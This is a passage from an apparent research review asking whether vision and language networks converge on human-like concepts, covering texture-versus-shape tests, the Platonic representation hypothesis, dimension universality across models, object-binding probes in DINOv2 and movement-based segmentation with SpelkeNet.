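ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions isn't surprising, because its definitions described kinds of object rather than particular photographs. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* likewise found that a language model's representations diverged from people's judgments on visually grounded dimensions. Gemini's lack of a dimension for red is more surprising, because it was shown the red objects. It did have dimensions for roundness and for crowded or grainy appearance, so it did represent some visual properties.

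Both models are now several generations old. A newer model, GPT-4o, also differed from people in a test that depends more on appearance. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o gave the same answer as people on 47% of triplets of materials, compared with 33% for guessing.

Can we treat a model's answers as a guide to its representations? Du and colleagues tested this with two open models, on 48 objects. They made one similarity matrix by asking each model and another from its activations, then compared both with the human matrix:

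| Model | Answers and activations | Answers and people | Activations and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (pictures and text) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Qwen2-VL seemed much more human-like in its answers than in its activations. But the researchers took the activations from the last layer of the part that processes pictures, while the answers also drew on the language part. The language part may group a dog and a fish together as animals even if the picture part places them far apart. It has also learned from a lot of text in which people compare things.

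A model's answers can also make it look worse, as with the open vision-language models that Athreya and Malladi tested. Human-like answers are weak evidence about any one layer, and finding a concept inside a model requires examining its activations.

Mahner's and Du's results don't establish that classifiers go by visual properties and language models by semantic ones, because the two groups of models were tested in different ways as well as trained differently. But Du and colleagues also applied the activation method to SimCLR, which is trained only on pictures, and found hardly any semantic dimensions. This fits with Mahner's results and suggests that training accounts for at least part of the contrast.

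### Texture or shape?

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures such as a cat with an elephant's texture. People mostly went by shape, but standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). For years, many researchers took this as evidence that convolutional networks, a family that includes ResNet-50 and VGG-16, have a built-in bias towards texture.

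Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test favoured that result. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than of the shape. It often included colours and pieces of outline too. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams* supports the point about the background, finding that removing the texture there raised ordinary networks' shape scores by as much as special training on restyled pictures had.

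Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by turning pictures grey. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted the results into 16 categories. These are some of the scores, as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

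| | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50's performance dropped most when the shuffling broke up the parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, rather than texture. The same design did much better with modern training, so the weakness doesn't come from the design itself. CLIP came closest to people on the first three tests, and EfficientNet came closest on colour. CLIP also had a smaller visual bias than the other networks in Mahner's comparison.

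The paper's title claims more than these results support. The researchers measured that smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left under a fifth of the shape. We would expect the stronger manipulation to reduce accuracy more. Comparing people with networks on the same manipulation avoids this problem, and the two still differ in how much losing texture affects them. With smoothing, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

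Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a more basic fault in the 2019 pictures. Many don't clearly show either object. When 88 people tried to identify the shapes and textures, they agreed with one another fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape correctly only 4% of the time and the texture 21%.

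The usual score doesn't show this, because it is only the share of correct answers that match the shape rather than the texture. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore made separate pictures for the two properties, using categories that people can recognise by shape alone, such as an hourglass, or by texture alone, such as a strawberry. Convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures in these pictures.

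So these networks can use shape, even if they go by texture when the two conflict. VGG-16's dimensions are consistent with this, since they included roundness, boxiness and tube shapes. A network's preference for one property in a forced choice is poor evidence that it can't use the other.

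## Do separately trained networks converge on human concepts?

VGG-16 has an "animal" dimension that misses some animals and includes some cages. This dimension is probably an accident of how VGG-16 learned if no other network has it. But if many separately trained networks have it, something they have in common must have produced it, which could be the world itself, the photographs they learned from, or the aims of the people who built them.

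### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality because they all learn from the same world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs of sheep and sentences about sheep are both shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should end up with much the same model of sheep.

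Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for one, so requiring a network to do many tasks narrows the possibilities. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

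The hypothesis predicts that vision networks become more alike as they become more capable, whatever their design. Huh and colleagues tested this on 78 vision models. For each photograph, they found its nearest neighbours in two networks' representations and counted how many were the same. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks tended to have similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

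Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap only reached 0.16 out of 1, meaning that they shared on average fewer than two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 of a neighbour among 1,024 pictures. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. More detailed captions raised the agreement, which suggests that part of the gap comes from what captions leave out.

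Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared model could be in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. Its best representation makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. If sheep and grass occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event also had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions both leave things out, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

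Huh and colleagues calculated the similarity between colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and the results roughly matched the similarities people perceive. Language models trained only on text gave a similar arrangement. But nothing in the formula favours human concepts in general. It makes a sheep similar to grass because the two occur together, whereas people would probably group the sheep with a polar bear, even though those two animals don't occur together. Networks could therefore converge on concepts that differ from people's.

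### Which dimensions recur across networks?

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the VGG-16 comparison, looked for both kinds of convergence in 162 vision models. The models were mostly convolutional networks and transformers, and had learned from labelled pictures, captioned pictures or pictures alone. The researchers recorded each model's representations of 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 of each object, at the layer before the output. For each model, they computed a matrix $S$ of the similarities between these representations. They then found a table $W$ that gave each photograph non-negative scores on 50 dimensions, chosen so that $WW^\top$ matched $S$ as closely as possible. These dimensions resemble those fitted to people's choices, but they come directly from the model's similarities.

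To see whether a dimension recurs in another model, the researchers compared its scores for all the photographs with the scores on each of the other model's dimensions. They then paired the two models' dimensions one to one, so that the total agreement was as high as possible. They measured agreement by the square of the cosine similarity. Because no score is negative, even unrelated dimensions agree a little. The researchers therefore shuffled the photographs in one model 1,000 times and found the level $a$ that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected agreement is

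$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-a}{1-a},\ 0\right).$$

For example, an agreement of 0.55 with a chance level of 0.10 becomes 0.50 after correction. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Even a perfectly shared dimension would probably score below 1, because the fitting gives slightly different dimensions each time. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, and the most widely shared dimension's score of 0.54 is 64% of that. Random noise and raw pixels both scored about 0.03.

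Online participants then looked at the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the pictures had a concept in common, an appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions least shared across networks, compared with 4% of the most shared. They saw a common concept, with or without a common appearance, in 80% of the most shared dimensions. The proportion with only a common appearance hardly changed with how widely the dimensions were shared.

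A typical rater matched the majority on only two thirds of the dimensions, but a check without raters gave a similar result. The researchers tried to predict each dimension from the meanings of the objects' names and, separately, from simple visual features such as colour and contrast. The more widely shared a dimension was, the better the names' meanings predicted it (rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 with two ways of representing meaning). How well the visual features predicted a dimension was unrelated to how widely it was shared.

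The networks agreed with one another even more in their early layers, where universality averaged 0.38, compared with 0.20 just before the output. But raters called only 3% of the early dimensions semantic. The two universality averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers matched each layer only with layers at the same depth in other models. Still, networks don't need human-like concepts to agree closely.

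### Are the shared dimensions more human?

Models whose dimensions were more widely shared also matched people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. To check whether the shared dimensions were responsible, Mahner, Roth and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half matched 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. That is still far below the noise ceiling of about 67%.

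The researchers found a similar pattern in recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. Universality correlated at 0.74 with how well a model's dimensions predicted the recordings, and the more shared half of the dimensions again predicted better.

These correlations may arise simply because widely shared dimensions group photographs of the same object together. To test this, the researchers controlled for how closely each model's dimensions followed the THINGS categories. The correlation with the macaque results stayed about the same, at 0.76, but the correlation with human choices fell to 0.58. Grouping by object may explain part of the link with people, but probably not all of it.

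AligNet is a more direct test because it retrains networks on human-like judgments. It raised universality in eight of nine models, from an average of 0.20 to 0.26. This fits the idea that a network becomes more typical as it becomes more human-like. However, AligNet also passes on what a strong network has learned, which accounted for much of the classifiers' improvement on broad triplets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human judgments from the effect of learning from a strong network.

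### Do design, data or size explain the sharing?

Universality was almost uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation −0.04) and with the number of parameters (correlation 0.08). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that larger and more capable models are more alike, but it doesn't directly contradict it. Huh and colleagues measured capability across many tasks and compared neighbours instead of dimensions. A network can also become very good at ImageNet by specialising in it.

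Mahner, Roth and colleagues then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

- **Architecture.** Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet labels, universality didn't differ significantly between architectures.
- **Training data.** Six networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet were no more universal than six trained on the standard one. Seven CLIP models with the same design, trained on different collections of web images, had unusually similar scores.
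- **Objective.** The researchers compared 25 networks with the same design and training pictures, each of which had learned a single visual task. Groups of similar tasks averaged only 0.05 to 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for all the models. Recognising objects gave the highest universality and removing noise from pictures the lowest.

The low scores of the single-task networks fit Huh's argument that having to do many tasks leaves a network fewer options. Variety in the training pictures may matter too. In a separate set of four small networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.06, while two trained on varied objects scored about 0.10. The face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so a lack of pictures doesn't explain that network's low score.

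The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. That seems right for architecture, but some of the comparisons were too small to rule much out. In a comparison of nine models trained with or without captions, the training objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What networks don't share

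Mahner, Roth and colleagues tested whether the dimensions that networks share matter more to how a network arranges objects than the ones they don't share. They removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarity matrix. The loss was unrelated to how widely other networks shared the dimension, with a rank correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and typically 0.08 within a network. Dimensions that no one could interpret and that other networks lacked contributed as much to a network's similarities as dimensions for animals or food.

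An account of a network based only on its shared dimensions would therefore be badly incomplete. For example, if a network places a dog close to a fish, half of the similarity might come from an animal dimension and the other half from a dimension that has no human name and no counterpart in other networks. Such unshared dimensions may also be one reason zero-shot scores are often low and rise after linear probing.

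The method may make networks look more different than they are. Some dimensions were unstable, with agreement as low as 0.23 between repeated runs on the same model, and a dimension that barely recurs in its own model is unlikely to recur in others. One-to-one matching also lowers scores when one network splits a dimension that another keeps whole. If one network has a single dimension for insects and another has separate ones for flying and crawling insects, at least one dimension will lack a good match. The two networks divide insects differently, but they may contain the same information about them. Splits probably don't explain most of the low scores, though, because a more flexible, regression-based comparison ranked the dimensions in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.82).

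As in the VGG-16 comparison, removing a fitted dimension doesn't show whether the network uses it to label pictures.

### How size can create agreement

Some of the evidence for convergence has a technical fault. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two common practices make large networks look more alike than they are.

The first problem is width, which is how many numbers a representation contains. Take two unrelated networks with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent, standardised features. The covariance between a feature of one and a feature of the other should be zero, but in a sample of $n$ pictures it will be slightly off. The squares of these errors have an expected total of

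$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}.$$

With 1,025 pictures, the total is 64 for two networks with 256 features each and 16,384 for two with 4,096 each. Measures that compare similarity matrices, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), partly adjust for the number of features, but their chance score still grows with $d/n$, the ratio of features to pictures. Wider networks therefore appear more similar even if they have nothing in common.

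Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high score by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pictures and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh's procedure. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the number of neighbours and pictures, so network width hardly affects it.

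The models increasingly matched in which pictures they placed close together, but not in the distances between pictures. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. For instance, two networks could both place spaniels next to poodles, while one places dogs near lizards and the other places them near sofas. This kind of match is compatible with many classifiers' poor performance on broad triplets.

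Gröger and colleagues say their result "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders the criteria for agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic claim requires the strongest, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end. Huh's comparison of the 78 vision models used neighbour overlap, so the correction for width probably changes that evidence little. But the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Huh and colleagues drew.

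Width and depth are unlikely to explain the results of Mahner, Roth and colleagues, who gave every model 50 dimensions, corrected for chance by shuffling and didn't search for the best pair of layers.

### The world or the photographs?

Even when the agreement between networks is real, its source is unclear. Most of these networks learned from photographs taken by people, who mostly photograph things that interest them, at a human scale. Adding satellite images and medical scans would give a wider sample, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them.

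Developers also select the networks, keeping designs that do well on tasks they care about. Huh and colleagues accept that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Mahner, Roth and colleagues likewise note that their models suit tasks people find useful and that their test pictures show everyday objects. The THINGS image set was also built from nameable objects, which favours dimensions that follow names.

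*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) accepts that models of text, pictures and sound share a structure, but rejects the conclusion that this structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. It suggests that the shared structure could come from the methods used to make representations, from how human brains process information, or from the conditions in which people live on Earth.

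Even if all networks had identical dimensions, the philosophical question of what those dimensions represent would remain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a better account of what fixes the content of a representation. Without one, researchers could mistake a spurious correlation for a real representation. For example, VGG-16's "animal" dimension could represent animals and make mistakes about cages, or it could correctly represent "animal or cage". If cages appear with animals across internet photographs, many networks could learn the same dimension, and their agreement would not make it the human concept.

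The best evidence against these objections comes from macaques. They didn't learn to see from captions or internet photographs, yet the dimensions that networks share predict macaque brain activity better than the unshared ones. This makes it hard to attribute the shared dimensions entirely to human labelling. The result is weaker evidence that any capable learner would find these dimensions, because macaques are our relatives and see the world at roughly the same scale.

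The pictures alone don't explain the sharing either. Untrained networks agreed with one another about as much as trained ones did (0.22 against 0.20), so design and pictures can produce shared dimensions without any learning. But these were mostly different dimensions. Untrained networks scored only 0.05 when matched with trained ones, and how much they shared with each other was unrelated to how well they predicted macaque brain activity. (It did predict how well they matched human choices, although their accuracy was barely above chance.)

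The result also largely held when the test pictures changed. When Mahner, Roth and colleagues used photographs of objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles, the models' universality rankings correlated at 0.81 with the original ones. But these were still photographs of objects that people use. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that agreement depends on the test data as well as the models, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

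A better test would use training pictures that people had little part in choosing, such as footage from a camera drifting in the sea. If a network trained on that footage developed the same dimensions as one trained on ImageNet, photographers' choices could not explain the match.

### What the natural abstraction hypothesis gains and loses

Critics of natural abstractions doubt that the world alone can determine which concepts a system learns. Two agents could see the same grid of pixels in the same way but have uses for different concepts. If one earns points for turning the top half black and the other for turning the border white, the first has a use for the concept "top half" and the second for "border".

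Defenders reply that the hypothesis mainly concerns systems capable enough to pursue many goals. A narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, and a more general one would need more. If the two agents shared a grid, for example, each would need the other's concept to predict its behaviour. The low universality of single-task networks is consistent with this reply. It also implies that universality should increase with general capability, but the evidence for that so far comes mostly from overlapping neighbourhoods.

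These results provide almost no support for **abstractability**, one of the hypothesis's three parts, because it is a claim about physical systems. The networks' similarities do fit fairly well into 50 dimensions, but the researchers chose that number, and the dimensions summarize the networks' similarities rather than the world.

Recognisable dimensions recur in networks with very different designs, which gives convergence some support. But even the most widely shared dimensions match much less closely across networks than across repeated runs on one model, and the unshared ones matter just as much to how a network arranges objects. The results support a limited form of convergence, in which networks come to share some concepts and many local neighbourhoods, but not a whole system of concepts.

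This evidence supports **human-compatibility** the most. People can interpret nearly all of the dimensions that networks share most widely, and these dimensions match human choices better than the rest. But the advantage is only five percentage points, and it comes from pictures of things that people have names for.

The results can't yet settle Wentworth's further claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, because a universality score is an average over 161 models. If half the models had a concept exactly and the others lacked it, the concept would score about 0.42, given the usual agreement of 0.84 between repeated runs. It could get the same score if every model had its own slightly different version. The first case would fit Wentworth's claim and the second would count against it, so the individual matches between models would be more informative than their average.

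## Do networks find objects and parts where people do?

Most of the pictures used to get these results show one nameable object near the middle, but ordinary scenes aren't already separated into objects. Before people or networks can compare the things in a scene, they have to work out which parts of the picture belong together. Computer scientists call this segmentation, and they call each resulting region a segment.

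There is no single right way to segment an image. A chair, for example, can be one object, or a back, a seat and some legs, or many small surfaces and edges (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026, *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*).

To score a network, researchers need a rule for what counts as one thing. Three rules are common, and they divide even a picture of a wine bottle on a table differently. If the rule is based on names, the segments are the things people have words for, such as the bottle, the table and the wall behind them. If it is based on appearance, the white label and the dark glass are separate segments, and so is the bottle's shadow. If it is based on movement, the bottle, label and cork are one segment because they would move together if someone pushed the bottle, and the wall is not an object.

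The movement rule comes from research on infants by the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others. Children in their first months already divide what they see into bounded units that move as wholes. Researchers use the term "Spelke object" for a group of things that reliably move together when pushed.

A network whose output differs from a benchmark's labels may be bad at finding objects, or it may group by a different rule from the one the benchmark's makers chose.

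### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Vision transformers, the design behind DINOv2 and many other image models, cut a picture into a grid of small square patches. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every patch, and the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these lists contain information about which patches belong to the same object.

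They used ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, and divided each picture into 1,369 patches. They then trained several kinds of probe to predict whether two patches came from the same object. If $x$ and $y$ are the representations of the two patches, the linear and quadratic probes are

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b), \qquad p_{\text{quadratic}} = \sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

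where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and training sets $w$, $W$ and $b$. The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. The quadratic probe multiplies the numbers of one patch by those of the other.

A simple case shows why multiplying works better. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for every patch of a dog and −1 for every patch of the grass around it. The sum is 2 for two dog patches, −2 for two grass patches and 0 for a mixed pair. Because the mixed pair's sum lies between the other two, no single cut-off can separate it from both. The products are 1, 1 and −1, so any cut-off between −1 and 1 separates the mixed pair from the matching pairs.

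The quadratic probe did much better than the linear one. Like the quadratic probe, attention multiplies patch representations together, so the network itself could use a signal in this form.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a program that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives each network's accuracy at its best layer and the share of that program's errors that the probe avoided.

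| Network | Accuracy | Errors avoided | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| ViT-L trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

MAE did worse than a much cruder rule that Li and colleagues also tried. The rule put two patches in the same object whenever the distance between their embeddings was below a fixed threshold, and it was right 77.2% of the time. MAE has the same basic design as the other large networks, so the design alone doesn't produce a strong signal about objects. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. DINO learns to match crops that often contain the same object. But DINOv2 also learned from many more pictures than MAE, so the objective may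 not explain all of the difference.

DINOv2 is clearly ahead of CLIP here, although it learned without captions, whereas CLIP matched people's similarity judgments better in Athreya and Malladi's comparison on THINGS. A network can therefore be relatively good at dividing a scene as people do but worse at matching their judgments of which things are alike.

The probe learned from objects that people had labelled, so its scores don't show that the network would divide a scene the same way without those labels.

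### Which car, or what kind of thing?

A probe could score well just by recognising categories. If it can distinguish dog patches from grass patches, it will usually be right about whether two patches belong to the same object, but it will fail when a picture contains two dogs.

Li and colleagues compared the quadratic probe with one that assigned each patch to a category and then checked whether the categories matched. The quadratic probe did better, so the representations contain more than category labels. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, it could also separate overlapping deer and connect disconnected visible pieces of the same deer.

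They then made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red of a car and of the boat's hull. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each individual car. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object.

The loss of position information seems to explain the last change. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer layer can distinguish two identical patches only by their positions. They trained another probe to read each patch's position from its representation, and the probe's errors rose sharply at layer 21.

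Overall accuracy was highest around layer 18, but the two identical cars were easiest to tell apart before layer 12. Scenes with two identical objects are probably too rare in ADE20K for mistakes about them to lower the average much. Anyone looking for a network's representation of a particular object, such as one patient among several, might therefore do better to search the middle layers than those near the output.

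### Does the network use the signal?

To find out, Li and colleagues used the trained probe to isolate the part of each patch's representation that carried the signal. At layer 18, they shuffled that part among the patches of a picture and left the rest of each representation in place. They also tried the opposite, replacing the isolated part with its average over the patch's true object.

They measured the effect on two kinds of segmentation. Semantic segmentation labels every patch with a category, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects. The scores are the percentage overlap with the correct regions.

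| | Unchanged | Signal shuffled | True average inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | 44.1 | 39.2 | 43.6 |
| Instance segmentation | 35.1 | 28.2 | 37.0 |

Shuffling lowered the instance score by about a fifth and the semantic score by about a ninth, as we would expect from a signal about which object a patch belongs to. Inserting the correct signal helped only with individual objects.

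The researchers trained the segmentation readouts themselves, so these results don't show that DINOv2 itself uses the signal. Better evidence comes from DINOv2's own training objective, where shuffling raised the error from 0.618 to 0.675.

This comes closer than decoding to satisfying Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept, which requires intervening on the representation, but it doesn't fully satisfy it. Shuffling any sizeable part of a representation might do some damage, so researchers would need to compare the result with shuffling a random part of the same size. Li and colleagues accept that the probe may not separate the signal cleanly from other features and that they have not established a causal link to segmentation performance. The probe's scores also correlated only modestly with how strongly patches attended to each other, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers.

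### Finding objects by pushing them

ADE20K defines objects mostly by name. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SpelkeBench, to test the movement rule instead. They took photographs that already had detailed outlines and removed the outlines of background, such as sky and ground, and then of things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They kept 500 pictures in which every remaining outline fitted Spelke's definition. They also outlined the objects in 50 pictures from robotics recordings.

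They also trained a network, SpelkeNet, to find such objects. It learned from thousands of hours of video to predict how each part of a picture might move next, and nobody gave it outlines. To get a segment from a still photograph, the researchers used what they call virtual pokes:

1. They had the network estimate which regions were likely to move, and chose a point in one of them. (In the main test, the benchmark supplied the point.)
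2. They told the network that the camera was still and that this point was moving in a certain direction.
3. The network predicted how everything else in the picture would move.
4. They repeated this with eight directions and three predictions for each.
5. They kept the regions whose movement consistently followed the poke.

For the last step, they calculated a score for each location $u$,

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f^{(r)} \cdot m^{(r)}(u),$$

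where $f^{(r)}$ is the direction of poke $r$ and $m^{(r)}(u)$ is the predicted movement at $u$. A cut-off on the score gives the segment.

Suppose we poke a mug to the right, up, left and down, each time by 1. The handle moves 0.9 in the same direction each time, so its score is 0.9. The table doesn't move and scores 0. A person in the background walks 0.5 to the right whichever way we poke the mug, which gives products of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. These also average 0, so the person isn't part of the mug.

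Several pokes are necessary because one poke can have more than one plausible result. If someone pulls your hand, only your arm may move, or your whole body may follow. In a later test with one prediction per poke, using eight pokes instead of one raised the share of objects found from 38% to 53%.

### What do SAM's extra segments reveal?

Venkatesh and colleagues compared SpelkeNet with SAM2, a version of Meta's Segment Anything Model. SAM2 learned from outlines that annotators supplied, and returns a segment for any point a user clicks. The researchers also got segments from DINO by taking the regions that the patch at the chosen point attended to most.

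To score a segment, they divided the area it shared with the correct outline by the area that either of them covered. This ratio, called intersection over union or overlap for short, is 1 for a perfect match. Recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict minimum overlaps.

| Network, given a point on each object | Recall | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.54 | 0.68 |
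| SAM2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| DINOv1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.25 | 0.49 |

DINO often merged objects of the same category, just as the later layers of DINOv2 merged the red cars. Li and colleagues trained a probe to extract information about objects, while this test only applied a cut-off to attention, so DINO's low scores don't contradict their results.

SAM tends to separate things that look distinct. It outlined logos on bottles, shadows, the parts of a camera lens and areas of human skin. SpelkeBench counts these segments as errors because none of them normally moves independently of what it belongs to. But a person could easily point to the logo, and a designer who wanted to change its colour would need exactly that segment. SAM groups by a different rule from SpelkeBench's, and many of its extra segments match things that people can also pick out.

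SAM2's results without a chosen point support this. When the networks had to find every object by themselves, SAM2 had a recall of 0.62, against 0.46 for SpelkeNet, and its average overlap was also higher (0.68 against 0.57). But only 11% of its segments matched a Spelke object, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's. SAM2 found more of the movable objects but mixed them in with many other segments, and it had no way to tell which segments would move as a unit.

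SAM2 seems to produce most of the segments that people would treat as objects but doesn't favour them, much as many networks underweight the information that people use to judge similarity. For a single chosen point, it can offer several segments, each with a confidence score. In the comparison above, the researchers used the segment with the highest score, which did better than a random choice but could still be a logo.

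The choice of rule affects photo editing. Venkatesh and colleagues used the segments to move objects within photographs and compared the results with photographs in which someone had physically moved the objects. With one editing program, the overlap between the moved object and its true position was 0.78 with SpelkeNet's segments and 0.63 with SAM's. SAM's segments often covered only part of the object, so the rest stayed behind.

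SpelkeNet had an advantage on SpelkeBench because its developers designed both around the same definition of an object. They also designed the poking procedure to group pixels by movement. The network itself learned to predict which things move together without being given names or outlines, which gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The support would be stronger if the network had grouped the pixels without a procedure built to find Spelke objects.

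### Does the movement rule settle what an object is?

A follow-up by the same group, *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it doesn't. The paper describes a broader model, PSI, which predicts both how a scene will move and how it will look. PSI's reported scores on SpelkeBench are the same as SpelkeNet's, so the new results are about parts and physical relations.

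When the researchers poked the lid of a laptop as if to close it, PSI could pick out the lid as a part that moves independently. On a benchmark of such parts, its segments overlapped the correct ones by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.29 for the next best method. Its average for whole objects was much higher, at 0.68, although the benchmarks differ too much for a close comparison.

Poking the bottom object in a stack also moved everything resting on it, so the segment contained several things that people would usually count separately. The prediction is correct, because a plate does carry its food with it. But what moves together depends on where and how someone pushes. By this measure, a laptop is one object when someone pushes it across a desk but two when someone closes it, because only the lid moves.

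The movement rule still leaves more than one way to segment a scene, but PSI can use the differences between the segmentations to infer which objects support others. The researchers estimated how likely each object was to move when another one did, then removed the object with the least effect on the others. By repeating this, they took a stack apart from the top.

### Natural and unnatural cuts

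If an object consists of two joined pieces, a cut at the join looks more natural to people than a cut through the middle of one piece. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested whether VGG-16, the classifier with the flawed "animal" dimension, had the same preference.

Jacob and colleagues tested for this preference by comparing distances. To people, an object broken at a natural join looks more like the whole than one broken elsewhere. A network with human-like parts should therefore represent the naturally broken object as closer to the whole. VGG-16 did so in its middle layers, but the order reversed in later ones. They counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last layer, so they listed natural parts among the properties that trained networks lack.

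Human-like grouping was clearest in the middle layers of both VGG-16 and DINOv2 and faded in later layers, even though the two networks differ in design and training and were tested differently. Looking only at the last layer would miss this pattern. The final layers of a classifier have to produce a category, and where the handle joins the cup doesn't matter much for that.

Newer networks might do better. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) provide pictures of natural and unnatural cuts for repeating the test, but they didn't include it in the nine experiments they ran on 15 networks, most of them newer.

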